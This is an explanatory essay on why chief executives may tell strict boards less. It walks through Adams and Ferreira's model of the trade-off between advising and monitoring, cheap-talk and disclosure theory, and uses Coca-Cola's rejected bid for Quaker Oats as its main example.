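# Why Executives Tell Strict Boards Less: The Trade-off Between Advising and Monitoring

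## What do boards do, and why do they depend on executives for information?

A board of directors governs a corporation on its shareholders' behalf. A business cannot incorporate without one. The board has final legal authority over the firm's decisions, but it meets only occasionally. Between meetings, it leaves a chief executive, whom it hired and can dismiss, to run the firm. In the United States and Britain, all directors sit on a single board. Several European countries divide the work between a management board, which runs the firm, and a separate supervisory board.

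Directors do two kinds of work. *Monitoring* means checking on executives, overruling them, setting their pay and, if need be, dismissing them. *Advising* means helping executives choose well while leaving the choice to them. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, observed that economists had studied monitoring at length and advising hardly at all, although the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, lists advice among a board's top five functions. Directors themselves seem to lean towards strategy. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, cite a 1992 survey by Ada Demb and Friedrich Neubauer in which 75% of respondents agreed that they set strategy and overall direction, 45% that they oversaw top management, and only 23% that they served as a watchdog for shareholders. (Few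 of those directors were American, and the survey is old.)

A board needs the same information to advise the chief executive as it does to monitor him, and most of that information comes from him. If telling the board more also makes it easier for the board to overrule him, he has a reason to tell it less. Adams and Ferreira therefore concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

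### One proposal, two uses for the same facts

In November 2000 Coca-Cola was negotiating to buy Quaker Oats, a maker of cereals and drinks, for about $14 billion. It mainly wanted Gatorade, a sports drink with about 73% of the US market and sales growing by about 10% a year, according to CNN's *Quaker's future unclear* (2000). Coca-Cola's own sports drink, Powerade, had 11%. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Coca-Cola's Plan to Buy Quaker Oats Loses Its Fizz* thought Coca-Cola could use its distribution network to sell Gatorade in countries where few people had heard of it. Others doubted that a soft-drink company could manage Rice-A-Roni and Cap'n Crunch, and regulators would probably have made Coca-Cola sell Powerade. The price was also high. The investor Warren Buffett, who sat on Coca-Cola's board, reportedly had reservations. On 21 November, after a long meeting, the board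 rejected the deal.

Suppose that Coca-Cola's staff had estimated how much Gatorade would sell abroad, how much management time the cereals would take, and how little Powerade would fetch in a forced sale. Directors who had bought food companies themselves could have used those estimates to improve the proposal, by lowering the bid or finding a buyer for the cereals first. They could also have used them to decide that no version of the deal was worth the price. A chief executive who wants help improving a proposal can't give directors the figures without also helping them judge whether to reject it.

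The refusal weakened Douglas Daft, Coca-Cola's new chief executive, though accounts of it differ. In a letter to senior staff, Daft thanked the board for its effort and presented the talks as a useful review of strategy. Joseph Bower, in a 2002 article that Adams and Ferreira quote, treated the episode as a board overruling its chief executive, and said that doing so by formal vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO". Bower wrote that Daft kept his job but was much less powerful afterwards. Bower's reading is more plausible, since a chief executive would be unlikely to tell his own managers that his board had overruled him. Dismissal was also a real threat at Coca-Cola. Daft's predecessor, Doug Ivester, had resigned at 52 after little more than two years in the job, and according to Fortune's *What Really Happened at Coke* (2000), leading directors had pushed him out.

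### Why directors rely on the people they monitor

Most outside directors have a full-time job elsewhere. Their general experience can help them decide whether to enter a new line of business, but they need the chief executive to tell them about the firm's costs, customers and options. Adams and Ferreira doubt that a board can get this information by ordering the chief executive to disclose everything and punishing any omission. Directors who spend so little time in the firm may not know what information they need, and they cannot easily punish the chief executive for withholding a report they never suspected existed.

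Outsiders supply some of the information that boards lack. Adams and colleagues think that a board can rarely detect wrongdoing directly and depends on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists to find it. These outsiders help much less when the board has to judge a proposal. An auditor who can check last year's accounts cannot tell the board whether Gatorade will sell in Brazil.

Economists use the term *private information* for what the executive knows and the board does not. It can do harm because the executive usually has interests that differ from those of shareholders. These include his *private benefits of control*, the pleasure or advantage he gets from making decisions himself, apart from the firm's profit. Adams and Ferreira give several reasons for such benefits. An executive may like being in charge. If people learn that the board chose a project, his subordinates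 may respect him less and become harder to manage, and other firms may value him less when he looks for his next job.

How much the board can learn from such an executive depends on what kind of information he has. He can show the directors a signed contract or withhold it, but he cannot change its terms. With a forecast, he can say "I am confident that this brand will do well in Asia" without penalty whether or not he believes it, and nobody in the room can check. This is *cheap talk*, and the classic model of it is by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). Suppose a chief executive would pay $1 billion more for a target than his directors would, and they know this. If they believed his exact valuation, he would add a billion to it. They therefore discount what he tells them, he inflates it further, and exact figures become meaningless. He may still be able to tell them roughly whether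 a target is worth a lot, but the further apart the two sides' interests are, the less precise his message can be. If the gap is wide enough, the directors learn nothing from him. Directors' advice has the same problem, because a director who wants a smaller deal also has a motive to shade his opinion.

### Types of director, and the committees

An *inside director* is also an executive of the firm. He knows a great deal about it, but his career depends on the chief executive, so he may be reluctant to dissent. An *outside director* is not an employee, and is *independent* if he also has no material business or family tie to the firm. Researchers often call outside directors with such ties "gray" or "affiliated". Studies frequently use the share of outside directors as a proxy for how strictly a board monitors, mainly because they are easy to count, while what happens in the boardroom is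 hard to observe.

Buffett's case shows that directors can be hard to categorize. He had been an outside director of Coca-Cola since 1989, and his company, Berkshire Hathaway, owned 8.1% of the shares, so he had more reason than almost anyone to watch management closely. Yet Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises funds on how to vote, urged shareholders to oppose his re-election because of his business dealings with the company, as the Los Angeles Times' *ISS Opposes Buffett’s Reelection at Coca-Cola* (2005) reported. It objected in particular to his place on the audit committee.

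Boards delegate much of their monitoring to committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and deals with the outside auditor. The compensation committee evaluates the chief executive and sets his pay. The nominating committee looks for new directors, which matters for monitoring because a chief executive who picks the directors also chooses who will judge him.

### The reforms of 2002 and 2003

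Accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom convinced many people in Washington that boards had been too friendly to management. According to Adams and colleagues, Enron's directors paid investors $168 million, including $13 million from their own pockets, and WorldCom's directors paid $36 million, including $18 million of their own. In February 2002 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, asked the stock exchanges to review their rules on corporate governance. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer.

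The statute and the exchange rules did different things. Under the Act, the SEC adopted a rule in April 2003 that bars exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee falls short of set standards. The requirement that independent directors form a majority of the whole board came from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, whose new rules the SEC approved on 4 November 2003. The text of the order, in the Federal Register (2003), gives the NYSE's tests in detail. A director fails them if:

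- he worked for the company within the past three years, or a close relative was one of its executive officers in that time;
- he or a close relative received more than $100,000 a year from it in direct pay within the past three years, apart from directors' fees and a few other exceptions;
- he now works for another firm, or a close relative is now one of its executive officers, and in any of the past three years that firm's payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's own revenue, whichever is greater. (A job that he has since left does not count.)

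Further tests cover links to the company's auditor and executives who sit on each other's pay committees. Nasdaq set some different limits, such as $60,000 on payments to a director. None of these numerical tests would disqualify an old friend of the chief executive.

The NYSE also required companies to have audit, compensation and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors, and to hold regular meetings of the non-executive directors without managers present. Most NYSE companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, and by the end of October 2004 at the latest. Companies in which one shareholder or group held more than half the votes did not need a majority of independent directors.

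Nearly all of these rules strengthened the board as a monitor, by giving directors more freedom to refuse a proposal and the chief executive less say over who the directors were. They did much less to change where directors get their information. The NYSE did require every company to have an internal audit function, and the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management, but the internal auditors mainly report on accounts and controls. A proposal to buy Quaker Oats would have reached a board in 2005 much as it did in 2000, through the chief executive.

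### Two ways to measure whether a board does any good

Researchers often use two measures of how shareholders fare to study whether stricter boards serve shareholders better.

The *announcement return* is the change in a firm's share price around an announcement, net of the market's movement. The simplest version subtracts the market's return from the firm's return over the same days, but many studies first adjust for how strongly the share usually moves with the market. On the day after Coca-Cola's board refused the Quaker deal, Coca-Cola's shares rose $4.38 to $59.63 by late afternoon, a gain of 7.9%. If the market had gained 1% that day, the announcement return would have been 6.9%. The rise is consistent with the shares' fall of nearly 8% two days earlier on reports of the bid (CNN, 2000).

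Researchers can compare boards by averaging these returns over many firms. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, describe a 1992 study by John Byrd and Kent Hickman of companies announcing acquisitions. The buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.33% over two days. The average fall was 0.07% for buyers with at least half of their directors independent, and 1.86% for the rest. These returns reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. PepsiCo later bought Quaker, and years afterwards the NZ Herald still described Coca-Cola's refusal to buy it as controversial because the decision had delayed Coca-Cola's entry into a lucrative market.

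*Tobin's q* is a firm's market value divided by the book or replacement value of its assets. If a firm's assets have a book value of $10 billion and investors value the firm at $15 billion, its q is 1.5. Researchers read part of the excess over 1 as a sign of good management, but other things also raise q. For example, accountants leave most of the value of a home-grown brand off the balance sheet, so a company like Coca-Cola will have a high q under almost any board.

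### Firms choose their boards

The obvious next step is to collect data on a few hundred firms and see whether those with more outside directors have higher profits or a higher q. Many people have done this, and Hermalin and Weisbach explain why the results are so hard to interpret. Leaving out the time subscripts, they describe a loop:

a = φc + ε

p = βa + η

c = μp + ξ

Here c is a characteristic of the board, such as its share of outside directors; a is something the board does, such as dismissing the chief executive; and p is the firm's performance. The coefficients φ, β and μ represent the strength of each effect, and the error terms ε, η and ξ represent everything else. A researcher who compares c with p directly wants to measure φ times β, the effect of the board on performance. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because performance also shapes the board, as the third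 equation shows.

In Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, a chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace and can use that bargaining power to get a less independent board. After poor results the chief executive has less power, and firms add independent directors. Better performance therefore leads to less independent boards (μ is negative). Independent boards will then tend to be found at struggling firms even if they have no effect on performance. If they do improve performance, the two effects can cancel and leave no visible correlation.

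Most studies found no visible correlation between the share of outside directors and firm performance. Hermalin and Weisbach list five that compare this share with accounting profits, and none reports a significant relationship. Two studies using Tobin's q also found nothing, as did attempts to use data on past performance to correct for the effect of performance on board composition. These results don't show that boards make no difference, because so many things affect a firm's profits that the influence of a few meetings a year could easily go undetected.

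A second difficulty is that firms need different kinds of boards, which would matter even if performance never affected the choice of board. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of two firms, and invented numbers can show the same thing. Let x be the number of outside directors. Firm 1 earns 10 − (x − 4)², so it does best with four, earning 10. Firm 2 is in a harder business and earns 6 − (x − 7)², so it does best with seven, earning 6. Suppose each firm has chosen its best number. A line through the two points slopes downwards, which could be misread as showing that each extra outside director lowers a firm's earnings by about 1.3. If Firm 2 cut its number to four on that basis, its earnings would fall from 6 to −3.

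Researchers have two main ways around this. They can study particular decisions, such as acquisitions or dismissals, because fewer other factors affect these than affect a firm's overall profits. Or they can study firms whose boards changed because someone outside the firm required it, as many did under the rules of 2003.

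## Why would a chief executive tell a strict board less?

In a model published in the Journal of Finance in 2007, Adams and Ferreira predict that a board above a certain level of independence learns nothing from its chief executive. They assume that a chief executive dislikes monitoring because he values control, but likes advice because it makes the firm more valuable and leaves the choice with him. They also assume that directors monitor and advise better when they know more, and that they depend on the chief executive for facts about the firm.

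Under these assumptions, the chief executive has a reason to talk and a reason to keep quiet. Solving the model shows which is stronger, and what kind of board shareholders should choose if they foresee what he will do.

### Who knows what, and who decides

The model covers a single unusual decision, such as whether to buy Quaker Oats, because a board has little advice to offer on routine business. Events happen in this order:

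1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board with a degree of independence I, between 0 and 1.
2. The chief executive learns a fact about the firm, θ, which identifies the set of projects worth investigating. With probability c, only he learns it, and he decides whether to tell the board. With probability 1 − c, the directors know it as well.
3. The directors spend their limited time investigating, and choose how intensively to monitor. Their monitoring intensity, π, is the probability that they will manage to take control of the decision.
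4. The results of the investigation arrive. Directors who knew θ discover ε, the project that would be best for shareholders. Directors who didn't know θ had no idea where to look and have learned nothing. If the board has taken control, it chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, after hearing the directors' advice.

Suppose Coca-Cola's chief executive had known that Quaker's value depended on whether foreign bottlers would agree to carry Gatorade. If he had told the directors, they could have called people they knew in bottling and worked out how much it made sense to bid. Without that information, they might have spent the week studying Quaker's cereal business instead.

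The model represents each project by a number y. Before anyone investigates, the best project ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

Shareholders: −(y − ε)²

Chief executive: −(y − ε + g)², plus b if he keeps control

Board: −(y − ε)² − π²/(2I)

Shareholders lose more the further the chosen project is from the best one. The chief executive prefers ε − g to ε, so g measures his bias about which project the firm undertakes. He also gets a benefit, b, from control, which he loses when the board takes over, even if the board then picks the project he wanted.

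The directors want what shareholders want, except that monitoring is a burden to them. They may dislike opposing the chief executive, and inside directors' careers depend on him. In the formula, this burden falls as I rises, so "independence" in the model means willingness to monitor, which is only loosely related to the number of outside directors. Adams and Ferreira accept that insiders might monitor well because they know more. But if that advantage were large enough, the ideal board would consist of insiders, so Adams and Ferreira assume that insiders' career worries outweigh it.

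### Why the directors' advice is vague

When the board doesn't take control, the directors can only tell the chief executive what they have found, and they have a reason to misreport it. Suppose g = 1/12 and the directors find that the best project is 0.5. If they say so and he believes them, he will choose about 0.42. If they say 0.58 and he believes them, he will choose 0.5, which is what they want. He knows this, so he can't take an exact figure at face value.

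This is cheap talk, with the directors as the senders. Sobel and Crawford, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), proved that the sender in such a situation reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With g = 1/12 there are two intervals, and the directors can say "low" (below 1/3) or "high" (above 1/3). If the chief executive hears "low", he takes the middle of the interval, 1/6, subtracts his bias, and chooses 1/12. If he hears "high", he chooses 7/12 by the same method. When the best project is exactly 1/3, it is equally far from both choices. Directors who find a lower number prefer the result of saying "low", and those who find a higher number prefer the result of saying "high", so none of them gains by lying. The "high" interval is twice as wide because the directors always want to push him upwards, and he allows for that.

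In general, the number of intervals N is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/g)

and the uncertainty that remains after the advice is

σ²ε = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

Without any advice, the uncertainty is the variance of a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which is σ²M = 1/12. With g = 1/12 and two intervals, σ²ε = 1/36, so even this crude advice removes two-thirds of the uncertainty. Halving the bias to 1/24 allows three intervals and reduces σ²ε to 1/72. Once g reaches 1/4 only one interval is left, and the advice is worthless. (A footnote in the 2005 working paper puts this limit at 1/12, but the formula gives 1/4.)

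The theorem behind this is sound, although its original proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) identified them and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

Which outcome to expect is less settled. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the directors talk nonsense and the chief executive ignores them, and there may be others with fewer intervals than the maximum. Adams and Ferreira assume that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, though they note that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin criticized this way of choosing in 1996. The assumption is fairly reasonable here because the two sides would agree on that equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when losses are squared like this, each side's loss equals the remaining uncertainty, plus a constant for one of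 them, so vagueness hurts both equally.

Directors might be franker than this if they want a reputation for honesty or for being easy to work with. Adams and Ferreira think the desire to be known as honest is too weak to remove the problem, because directors shade their advice in shareholders' interests and care more about being known for protecting those interests. The desire to be known as easy to work with applies mainly to less independent boards. In an extension of the model, directors whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's also give more precise advice, which is a further argument for a friendly board.

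### Why an informed board monitors more

A board decides how closely to monitor by comparing what shareholders lose if the chief executive makes a decision with what they lose if the board makes it.

Take a board that knows θ. If the chief executive keeps control, he acts on vague advice and subtracts his bias, so shareholders lose σ²ε + g² on average. If the board takes control, it chooses the best project and they lose nothing. The directors weigh that gain against the cost of monitoring, and choose

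π = I(σ²ε + g²).

A board that doesn't know θ gains less by taking control. It has to guess, and its best guess is the midpoint, 1/2. It avoids the chief executive's bias but not the uncertainty. It therefore chooses

π = Ig².

Disclosure raises the chief executive's chance of losing control by Iσ²ε. With g = 1/12 and a fully independent board (I = 1), that chance rises from about 0.7% to about 3.5%.

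This difference comes entirely from the vagueness of the advice. If the directors could tell the chief executive exactly what they had found, σ²ε would be zero, and a well-informed board would gain no more by taking over than an uninformed one. The chief executive could then disclose without any extra risk. Adams and Ferreira say that most of their results hold even if directors always tell the truth, but this requires something else to make the message imprecise. They suggest that the chief executive might misread it.

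### When the chief executive discloses

The chief executive's expected payoff if he discloses is

−σ²ε + b + I(σ²ε + g²)(σ²ε − g² − b)

and if he doesn't, it is

−σ²M + b − Ig²(g² + b).

If we subtract the second from the first, the terms containing g² cancel. He discloses if

(σ²M − σ²ε) + Iσ²ε · σ²ε − Iσ²ε · b ≥ 0.

The first term is the value of better advice to the chief executive. The second is a smaller benefit, which is that the board is better informed in the cases where it would take control anyway. The third is his expected loss, which is the extra chance of losing control multiplied by how much he values control.

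Solving for I gives the highest level of independence at which he will still disclose:

I′ = (σ²M − σ²ε) / (σ²ε(b − σ²ε)).

He discloses everything to a board with I at or below I′, and nothing to a board above it. (If b is no greater than σ²ε, he discloses to any board.) With g = 1/12, the formula becomes

I′ = 2 / (b − 1/36).

He therefore tells a fully independent board what he knows only if b is at most about 2.03. Suppose that b = 4. If he discloses to a fully independent board, he gains 0.056 from better advice and 0.001 from better-informed monitoring but loses 0.111 from reduced control, so he says nothing. Halving the board's independence halves that loss, to just under what he gains, so he discloses. The highest level of independence at which he discloses is about 0.50.

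Bias alone doesn't keep a chief executive quiet. A biased chief executive with b = 0, who cared which project the firm chose but not who chose it, would tell even the strictest board everything. The bias matters because it makes advice vaguer, which lowers the value of the advice and increases the extra monitoring. If g falls from 1/12 to 1/24, the chief executive will disclose to a fully independent board for any b up to about 5.01.

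The chief executive also wouldn't gain by reporting a false θ. Directors who believed him would investigate the wrong projects, give useless advice, and take control more often than if he had said nothing.

### The board that shareholders would choose

Shareholders prefer a stricter board as long as the chief executive keeps talking to it. If they want him to disclose, they should therefore choose the strictest board that he will still talk to. Their choice has three possible outcomes:

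- The board is fully independent and the chief executive discloses anyway, because I′ is at least 1. This is the best outcome for shareholders.
- The board's independence is I′, which is less than 1, and he discloses. Shareholders have given up some monitoring in return for information.
- The board is fully independent and he discloses nothing. Shareholders have decided that his information isn't worth the monitoring they would have to give up.

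If b is again 4 and the directors have no other way to learn θ, shareholders expect to lose much less with the friendly board (about 0.034) than with a fully independent board that the chief executive tells nothing (about 0.090).

The comparison changes if the directors can sometimes learn θ for themselves. A fully independent board that knows θ does slightly better than the friendly one, with a loss of 0.0335 compared with 0.0341. The advantage is so small that shareholders should still choose the friendly board unless c, the chance that only the chief executive is informed, is below about 1%.

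Adams and Ferreira prove that once c is high enough, shareholders never choose a board that will be told nothing. In this example, about 2.1% is high enough, however much he values control. Below that level, the best degree of independence first falls and then rises again as b increases. With c = 1.5%, for instance:

| Chief executive's benefit from control, b | Best independence, I | Does he disclose? | Chance that the board takes control |
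|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.67 | Yes | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.33 | Yes | 1.2% |
| 8 | 1 | No | 3.4% |

As b rises toward about 6.8, shareholders have to choose increasingly friendly boards to keep the chief executive sharing information. (The working paper calls this decline in independence linear, but its own formula gives a curve that flattens as b rises.) Above that point, shareholders do better to return to a fully independent board and rely on what it can discover without his help.

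This pattern would make the model harder to test. Fully independent boards appear at both ends of the table, and the chief executive confides in one but tells the other nothing. A researcher who counted outside directors could not tell the two boards apart, and a regression that fitted a straight line between independence and private benefits might find no relationship. Adams and Ferreira think it would be hard to observe how much executives tell their boards, so they suggest studying how independence and monitoring vary with private benefits instead. They warn that this works only if something outside the model determines those benefits.

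The example may also make the case for a friendly board look too strong, because its numbers depend on the scale of the monitoring cost, which Adams and Ferreira chose for simplicity. A well-informed, fully independent board takes control only 3.5% of the time, so shareholders give up very little by choosing a friendlier one. Even with a board that gave advice but never monitored, they would lose only 0.0347. If the monitoring cost were a tenth as large, the same independent board would take control 35% of the time, and the chief executive would disclose to it only if b were at most about 0.23. The trade-off would remain, but at b = 0.4 the friendly board would be the better choice only if c were above about 8%, instead of 1%.

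### How much depends on the assumptions?

The algebra is straightforward, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Some of them are contestable, and models with different assumptions can reach the opposite conclusion. Levit (2019), in *Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, wrote that how communication and intervention interact was still little understood.

**The board cannot commit to a level of monitoring.** Shareholders in the model can choose the directors, who change infrequently, but they can't fix how hard those directors will monitor. The directors decide that after they have heard from the chief executive. Everything depends on this. Suppose that the board could promise to monitor with the same intensity π whatever he told it. His gain from disclosing would then be

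σ²M − σ²ε + πσ²ε,

which is always positive. He would disclose to the strictest board in the world, because silence would no longer protect him. It follows that a high level of monitoring does not silence him by itself. He stays silent because his own disclosures would raise it. (Having different people advise and monitor is another way to break this link, and Adams and Ferreira also analyse a two-board version of the model.)

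A real board might struggle to keep such a promise. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2021) observe that economists usually assume boards have little power to commit, but that some firms have designed formal decision protocols since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A protocol can specify which proposals come to the board, and when, but it is harder to see how it could stop directors from acting on a damaging fact once they know it. Suppose Coca-Cola's board had promised to review the Quaker bid no more severely than usual, and then learned that foreign bottlers would refuse to carry Gatorade. Few directors would feel bound by the promise, so economists' usual assumption seems roughly right for large, unusual decisions like this one.

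*Biased Boards*, a theoretical paper on directors whose preferences differ from shareholders', finds that if the board's bias is fixed, commitment improves communication, so directors need to spend less effort on advising and monitoring. Yet shareholders may still be better off with a board that cannot commit.

Strict boards can also be weakened by an inability to commit to monitoring in advance. Drymiotes (2007), in *The monitoring role of insiders*, considers directors who decide whether to monitor after the executives have done their work. By then, a fully independent board may no longer find monitoring worthwhile, while one with inside directors may still have a reason to monitor. If so, less independent boards can sometimes monitor more effectively, and Adams and Ferreira's *I* would no longer correspond to independence in the ordinary sense.

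**The chief executive either reveals θ or keeps it to himself.** Real executives have many intermediate options, but some of these would change little. Suppose he could give the directors a hint that led them to ε half the time, and they would know whether it had worked. The hint would halve both his gain and his loss from full disclosure, so he would still prefer full disclosure if the gain were larger and silence if the loss were larger.

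The assumption matters more if he can choose *what* to disclose. He might ask the directors how to persuade foreign bottlers to carry Gatorade, and not mention what the cereals would cost to run. He would get useful advice on distribution without helping them much to judge the deal as a whole. Because he can share some information and withhold the rest, he has less reason to keep quiet altogether, and the sharp threshold at I′ would probably become a gradual decline in what he discloses. A strict board would still hear less, and what it heard would be harder to use against him.

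Adams and Ferreira assume that shareholders choose the board. They admit that shareholders may have little real control over who the directors are, but think that activist institutions and the threat of takeover may push firms towards the board shareholders would have chosen. This is the least convincing of the assumptions. Hermalin and Weisbach's work suggests that a successful chief executive bargains for a less independent board, and Adams and Ferreira themselves cite a 1998 model by Vincent Warther in which directors stay passive because management can eject them.

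The two explanations lead to different boards. At b = 4, shareholders want I to be about 0.50, but the chief executive would prefer it close to zero because he could then get advice with almost no risk of losing control. The model shows that shareholders could want a friendly board, but they may not have chosen the friendly boards we observe. If a firm's chief executive picked the directors, a friendly board there is weak evidence for the theory.

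**Contracts cannot force disclosure.** If the chief executive always knew θ, the board could threaten to punish him for not revealing it, and would never have to carry out the threat if it worked. Adams and Ferreira rule this out by assuming that he sometimes has nothing to report, so when he is silent, directors cannot tell whether he is withholding information. They state this assumption but do not include it in their equations. They also assume that the firm has already done whatever it can through pay to align his interests with shareholders'.

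Rewards look more promising, since the directors would only have to recognize useful information when they received it, but in the example they would be expensive. At b = 4, the chief executive would need about 0.0548 to offset his loss from disclosing to a fully independent board. If his payoffs and the shareholders' are in the same units, shareholders would lose 0.0335 on the project and 0.0548 on the reward, or about 0.088 in total. That is barely better than the 0.090 they would lose if he said nothing, and far worse than the 0.034 they would lose with the friendly board. The reward has to be so large because he would be giving up part of his control over the firm. The friendly board lets him keep more of that control, and shareholders lose very little as a result, as long as monitoring would rarely have succeeded anyway.

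## Why do executives hold back bad news?

The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's 2007 model keeps quiet so that he can retain control of a decision. Executives may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. If Coca-Cola had bought Quaker, Douglas Daft might have learned a year later that Gatorade was selling badly in Brazil. The directors could no longer have stopped the purchase, but they could have dismissed him if they concluded that he had misjudged it. Economists say that an executive has *career concerns* when he acts differently because of what others will infer about his ability.

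### Why silence should not protect him

According to a well-known argument in economics, an executive could not hide bad news for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, in work on sellers who know how good their products are. It applies to information that the executive can prove or withhold but cannot falsify, such as last quarter's sales.

Suppose an executive's news has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and he wants the board's estimate of it to be as high as possible. If the directors read nothing into silence, they would put a silent executive's news at 0.5. Any executive with better news would therefore show it to them. Only executives with news below 0.5 would stay silent, so the directors would lower their estimate to 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 would speak up as well. The estimate would then fall to 0.125, 0.0625, and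 eventually 0. Economists call this *unraveling*. By the end, the directors learn everything, because they treat silence as the worst possible news.

Disclosure costs can interrupt the process. If it always costs 0.1 to disclose, perhaps because a report takes time to prepare, an executive with news below 0.2 stays silent. At exactly 0.2, disclosing leaves him with 0.1, the same as staying silent, because the average of the news below 0.2 is also 0.1. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value of the news, though in some cases there may also be equilibria in which executives disclose only part of what they know. For example, the directors could still learn everything if disclosing cost a tenth of the news's value.

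Fear of dismissal doesn't stop unraveling by itself either. An executive who would lose his job for bad news would also lose it for staying silent if the directors took his silence to mean the worst. Silence can help him only if the directors have some reason not to assume the worst.

### He may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed a reason why managers are reluctant to release information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. Investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent to hide bad news can be mistaken for one who is silent because he knows nothing.

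Directors also have good reason to doubt that a chief executive has heard all the bad news. He relies on subordinates for information, and Roychowdhury et al. (2016) point out that career concerns and competition for resources can lead divisional managers to distort information or withhold it from top management. If he says he has heard nothing about Brazil, he may be telling the truth.

To see how much he can hide, suppose that he has news with probability q and withholds it if its value is below t. When he is silent, the directors' estimate is

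[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

The first term on top covers executives without news, for whom the best estimate is ½. The second covers executives who are hiding news, which averages t/2. An executive whose news is worth exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so the estimate has to equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that he has news, q | He withholds news below | Chance that he is silent | Share of silences that hide news |
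|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The surer the directors are that he has news, the more suspicious his silence looks and the less he can hide. At q = 1 the threshold is zero and unraveling is complete. But even when the directors are 99% sure that he has news, he can hide the worst 9% of it.

The directors' estimate after silence is also lowest at this threshold, t. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates two effects of raising the threshold, which means withholding more. Silence becomes more likely to mean that the executive is hiding something, which lowers the estimate, but the news he hides is better on average, which raises it. The first effect is stronger below t and the second is stronger above it. He withholds bad news even though the directors are as sceptical of silence as they could reasonably be.

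So far the executive has wanted the directors' estimate to be as high as possible. Suppose instead that he only wants to keep his job, and that the directors will dismiss him if their estimate falls below 0.3, which is what they would expect from a replacement. He now hides any news below 0.3. At q = 0.5, the directors' estimate after silence is 0.42, so they keep him however bad his news is. At q = 0.9, it is 0.24, so they dismiss him. They start dismissing silent executives when q exceeds about 0.82. But at q = 0.9, about 27% of the silent executives they dismiss had nothing to report.

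### A forecast can prove him wrong

Executives in Dye's model hide only bad news. In the 2003 version of their theory, Adams and Ferreira describe a chief executive who may also hide good forecasts, because the board will think less of him if a forecast turns out to be wrong.

Neither the executive nor the directors know how able he is, but the directors think well enough of him that his job is safe for now. He gets a reading of market conditions, which are either good or bad. An able executive always reads them correctly, and a less able one does so with probability p. If he shares his reading, the directors combine it with what they know about the industry and recommend for or against a project. Both sides want the project to succeed, so they don't have the kind of disagreement that made advice vague in the 2007 model.

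Later, with probability π, the board monitors the executive. It then learns the true market conditions and, with probability d, also learns his ability directly. The directors can compare his reading with the true conditions only if he shared it. A wrong reading proves that he is one of the less able executives, and they dismiss him.

Let a be the initial probability that he is able. Sharing his reading then raises his chance of dismissal by πf, where

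f = (1 − d)(1 − a)(1 − p).

(The working paper has a + (1 − a)(1 − p) in place of the last two factors. That must be a mistake, since it would have boards dismissing executives who were certain to be able. The conclusions don't depend on it.) He shares his reading if

wR + πwN ≥ πfb.

Here w is his share of the firm, R is what better advice adds to the project, N is what the firm gains from a better-informed decision about keeping him, and b is what his job is worth to him. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he is able, a less able executive is right 75% of the time, and the board never learns his ability directly. Then f is 5%. Suppose also that better advice would add $100 million, N is $1 million, and his job is worth $50 million to him. If he owns 1% of the firm, he will talk to the board only if its chance of monitoring him is below about 40%. If he owns 2.5%, he will talk to any board.

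This motive for silence is harder to remove than the wish to keep control. In the 2007 model, a board that could promise a fixed level of monitoring would hear everything. In the 2003 model, the level is already fixed, yet the executive may still say nothing, because the same amount of monitoring reveals more about him once the directors know what he predicted. To get him to speak, they would have to promise not to act on what they found. Ling (2012), in *Ex Ante Severance Agreements and Timely Disclosures of Bad News*, takes this point from a 1997 model by Steven Levitt and Christopher Snyder, and adds that boards find such a promise much harder to make about bad news than about good.

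The model depends heavily on the assumption that the executive's job is safe to begin with. If the directors already planned to replace him, a correct forecast might change their minds and a wrong one could do him no further harm, so he would want them to know what he had predicted. Career concerns should therefore lead executives in good standing to say less, and may lead those in trouble to say more.

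Adams and Ferreira used data on 358 Fortune 500 companies in 1998 to test the model's prediction that monitoring first falls and then rises as the chief executive's shareholding or private benefits increase. They measured monitoring by the share of outside directors and by the share of directors' meeting time that went to monitoring committees. Both measures showed roughly the predicted curve, but the correlation between them was only 0.24, so studies that rely on the first may be unreliable. Adams and Ferreira used length of service as a proxy for private benefits, and firms choose their boards, so they claimed only that the evidence was "at least not inconsistent" with the model. The data also don't include what anyone told a board.

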